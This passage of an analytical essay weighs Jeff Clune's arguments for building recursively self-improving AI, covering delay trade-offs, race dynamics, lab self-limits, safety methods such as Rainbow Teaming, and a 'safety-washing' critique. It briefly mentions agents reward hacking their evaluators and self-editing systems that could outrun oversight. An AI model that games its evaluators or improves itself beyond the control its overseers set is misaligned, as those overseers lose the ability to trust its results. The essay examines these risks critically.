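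Few critics propose never building the technology, so the more useful comparison is with building it later. If a delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by Δp and costs D in lost benefits, the delay is worthwhile when

Δp × (G + L) > D

Clune's most moving examples, children dying of leukemia and parents developing Alzheimer's disease, are about D. People who might otherwise have lived would die during a delay, and critics often leave this out. But the examples don't settle the matter. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as success is good, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 6% of everything success would bring. Clune would need to show that waiting would lose more than that, or that it would not reduce the risk. He would also need to subtract from that loss the benefits that ordinary AI progress could deliver without self-improving systems.

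### His second reason: someone will build it anyway

Clune believes that it is "inevitable" that people will build self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe. Even if he is right that it is inevitable, it could still arrive sooner or later, and under better or worse conditions. He gives a 50% chance that it will not arrive within five years. To reach his conclusion, he therefore also has to assume that his own work doesn't speed up its arrival by enough to cancel the good he does.

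If Clune's work brings the technology forward by m months, and each lost month of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by b, he has to lower that chance by more than m × b in some other way to reduce the risk overall. He estimates neither quantity. His backers are paying for speed. Recursive believes it is on the fastest path to surpassing human intelligence, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said in an Amazon announcement (2026) that its system had outperformed "years of human optimization" and that the advantage would compound as its research loops ran autonomously. If Socher is right, the company will speed up the arrival of self-improving AI. If he is wrong, Clune's participation does less harm, but the company also has less influence over how safely others build such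 AI.

Clune's best defense is that other companies are much larger, so his effect on the timing is probably small. That may be true, but several academic teams built on the Darwin Gödel Machine's ideas or code, which suggests that some of their systems would have appeared later, or not at all, without it.

Belief in inevitability can also help to make itself true. Vincent Conitzer, a researcher who applies game theory to AI, considers how to decide whether to start recursive self-improvement when a rival faces the same choice. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. A simple invented example shows why the framework matters. Suppose two developers can each start or wait, with these payoffs for the one deciding:

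| | Rival waits | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Start | 3 | 2 |

If q is the probability that the rival waits, waiting yields 4q on average and starting yields 3q + 2(1 − q), so waiting is better when q is above two thirds. Both developers would prefer that both wait, but each will start if it doubts the other enough, and every public statement that the technology is inevitable gives it more reason to doubt. If the payoff for starting alone were 5 instead of 3, starting would be better whatever the rival did, and Clune's pessimism would be justified unless somebody could change the payoffs, but nobody knows which game describes the real situation.

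Events in 2026 suggest that the pace is at least partly a matter of choice. During the UN General Assembly, three civil-society groups published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Four days later, Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for pressure on AI companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately (*Statement*, 2026).

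Companies have set some limits themselves. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on making later models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes the promise and thinks it would limit the "recursive" part of the process. Two weeks is short, as Amodei concedes, but the promise shows that a competing company can accept a limit.

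Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had proposed a stronger rule in June, in a thread quoted by Willison (2026). The lab with the best model would give everyone else access to it but would not use it for its own frontier research. Howard writes that the frontier "by definition" would not advance, but a rival could use the model to overtake the leader. Howard himself doesn't want to slow self-improvement. He was arguing that a company that says it wants to slow down should restrict itself first.

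### His third reason: self-improvement can serve safety

Clune writes that open-ended algorithms and recursive self-improvement can make AI development safer, and he cites three methods that he or his colleagues at Recursive worked on. Rainbow Teaming generates many different prompts meant to make a model misbehave, Automated Capability Discovery uses models to explore what a model can do, and Foundation Model Self-Play invents new strategies. He says such methods find surprising abilities and failures in leading models, which helps people understand and automatically patch them.

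Rainbow Teaming is the strongest example, and critics of open-ended AI largely accept it. Sheth and colleagues describe how it and related work use adversarial prompts to retrain models and make them more robust. They also recommend open-ended AI for testing other models and for automating research into how models work internally.

But Rainbow Teaming supports a weaker claim than Clune makes. It searches for prompts but doesn't rewrite itself to search better, so it is evidence that open-ended search can help safety. Clune also needs evidence about recursive self-improvement. Finding failures also doesn't show that they can be fixed. A convincing test would compare how often attacks on a model succeeded before and after a patch, using attacks the patch had not covered, and would check that the model wasn't just refusing more requests in general.

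Clune's essay doesn't mention a more relevant example he had available, the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination case study, in which agents edited themselves to reduce a fault that matters for safety. The case study was too small to be good evidence for or against his claim, but few published experiments test that claim so directly.

### What Recursive Superintelligence has promised

Clune writes that Recursive "will prioritize safety and alignment" and will expand those efforts "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. This pledge doesn't specify what the company must do or what would count as failure, and it leaves the company to decide when more is needed. Clune names no share of staff or computing budget for safety, no dangerous ability that would trigger a pause, and no outsider with power to object.

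Amodei's 14-day promise is a useful comparison because it is specific enough for an Anthropic employee to report a breach. According to Reece, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a vaguer promise the same day, writing that there should be "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI becomes. Clune's wording is closer to theirs, though he had less to be specific about because Recursive was a new company with fewer than 30 staff.

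By July, Recursive had signed a multi-year agreement worth $410 million to run its research on Amazon's cloud service. Amazon's announcement describes the company as building AI that experiments with how to "safely improve itself", but mentions no safety measures. If Recursive reserved 1% of the $410 million for safety experiments, it would have $4.1 million, enough for about 186 runs at $22,000 each, the cost of one Darwin Gödel Machine run. One of those runs could repeat the case study with hundreds of tasks instead of three.

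Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* describes one concrete precaution. The company chose its first tasks partly because it could harden their evaluators against reward hacking. On one task, training a small language model on a fixed budget, its system lowered the error measure from 0.9372 to 0.9109, or about 3%. Recursive also released material from the runs for others to inspect. Hardening evaluators is good practice, and the Darwin Gödel Machine case study shows why. But it also serves the company's own interest in real results, and it protects only the score. An agent could earn a legitimate score and still do something unsafe.

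The move from a university project to a company also makes safety promises harder to assess, because companies have good commercial reasons to keep their methods private. Zhang and colleagues published their agents' outputs, so outsiders could test the claims in their safety section. Schlak found Recursive's founders guarded about exactly how they were proceeding.

One of the company's lead investors uses its safety record as a selling point. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by GV, a venture firm owned by Google's parent company, credits the founders with "pioneering continuous safety loops" such as Rainbow Teaming, in the same sentence as a breakthrough in image recognition. The founders deserve credit for the research, but Rainbow Teaming finds weaknesses in a model, and the phrase "continuous safety loops" could lead readers to think the founders already have a way to keep a self-improving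 system safe.

### The safety-washing argument

People have made parts of the safety-washing argument about these papers without putting them together. Assembled, it would run like this:

1. Research on self-improving agents makes AI more capable in a way that adds to the danger.
2. The safety sections make the research look better controlled than it was.
3. People who might have objected or stepped in believed them.
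4. The precautions did not reduce the danger enough to make up for this.
5. Therefore, the safety sections mainly served to reassure people about research that made the world less safe.

A charge of deceit would also need evidence that the researchers intended it.

The claim about danger has some support, since an evolved scaffold helped a newer model even more than the one it evolved with, and outside teams built on the work. The journalist Eoin Higgins rejects the premise altogether. In *Hyster-AI* (2026), he writes that fears of AI spiraling out of human control have no basis in reality, though he allows that recursive self-improvement sounds concerning at first. A more limited reply is that the largest companies were automating their own research anyway, so a few academic papers changed little. This reply also weakens Clune's defense, because work too small to speed anyone up is probably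 too small to do much for safety, unless its safety lessons spread more easily than its methods, and so far the methods have spread further.

It is also hard to know when self-improving AI would become dangerous. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. Without an agreed line, Zhang and colleagues can argue that the Darwin Gödel Machine is well short of it even if a critic thinks the system has crossed it.

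The critics' best evidence that the safety sections gave too good an impression is the Darwin Gödel Machine paper's use of "human oversight" and "never unsafe". The researchers' best reply is that they erred in both directions, since the STOP abstract and Sakana AI's announcement of The AI Scientist overstated the danger. They also published most of the facts that critics now use against them. Critics can answer that overstating the danger can also help the researchers, because it is good publicity.

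The argument is weakest in claiming that anyone with influence relied on the safety sections. One commenter on a website repeated that the Darwin Gödel Machine showed no harmful behavior, and GV, which had an interest in praising the company, publicly praised its founders' safety record. Neither could have stopped an experiment. There is no public sign that an ICLR reviewer, a funder or an official dropped an objection after reading a safety section.

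Researchers could test this by giving one group of reviewers a paper with its safety section and another group the same paper without it, then asking both to rate the risk. They would need about 63 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 175 per group for a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Reading about dangers could easily make reviewers more worried, which might surprise both sides.

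Another criticism is that the precautions did too little. The most extreme version is that safety measures make things worse by allowing dangerous work to continue. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* makes this charge in its title, against safety research in general. A thought experiment from the philosophy of AI safety illustrates the reasoning with a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would let the climber get higher, and a fall from higher up is worse, so giving them chalk is a mistake.

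The conclusion depends on the fall being certain. If chalk halves the chance of falling and lets the climber go half as high again, and the harm is proportional to the height, the expected harm drops to 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of what it was. The comparison also fits these papers badly, because the research did not need the precautions to continue. Several of the same people had run The AI Scientist with minimal sandboxing the year before. Adding a container made the next project safer but probably didn't determine whether it happened. The criticism is stronger when applied to the published method, which other people can run without a container.

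There is no evidence that any of the researchers set out to deceive. Clune's essay reads as sincere, although he wrote it after co-founding a company whose value depends on the research, and people in that position usually find good reasons to continue. Even if he is sincere, the milder charge that incentives skewed the work would remain.

A reader who gave each of the first four premises a 70% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four are true at about 24%. This is a rough guide at best, but it helps explain why critics have mostly made narrower charges.

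| Critic | Target | Charge, in the critic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger | Research on recursive self-improvement, including the ICLR workshop | "Unconscionable", and unserious about its effect on society |
| Mowshowitz | The AI Scientist | The researchers ran it without a proper sandbox and seemed to enjoy the warning signs |
| Ottenheimer | The Darwin Gödel Machine | "One system talking to itself", with no independent check |
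| Sheth and colleagues | Open-ended AI in general | Significant, underexplored risks that people must address before deployment |
| Future of Life Institute | Anthropic | A "reckless race" |

The last entry is the Future of Life Institute's November statement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). By then critics were mainly targeting the largest companies rather than academic prototypes. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a physics professor who calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Krueger had also turned to the companies. In a radio interview summarized in Chicago's Morning Answer's *David Krueger on AI*, he said that they were in effect taking their hands off the wheel, and that nobody should be doing this. He has also founded Evitable,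 a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risks and whose name contradicts Clune's second reason.

None of the charges in the table includes the word "safety-washing" or concerns a misleading safety section. People who did use the word applied it to other things, as Ren and colleagues did to safety benchmarks. Krueger complained of nearly the opposite, that the workshop's organizers had said too little about safety. They could have formally answered this complaint by adding a few paragraphs to their website, but he would presumably still have called the workshop unconscionable.
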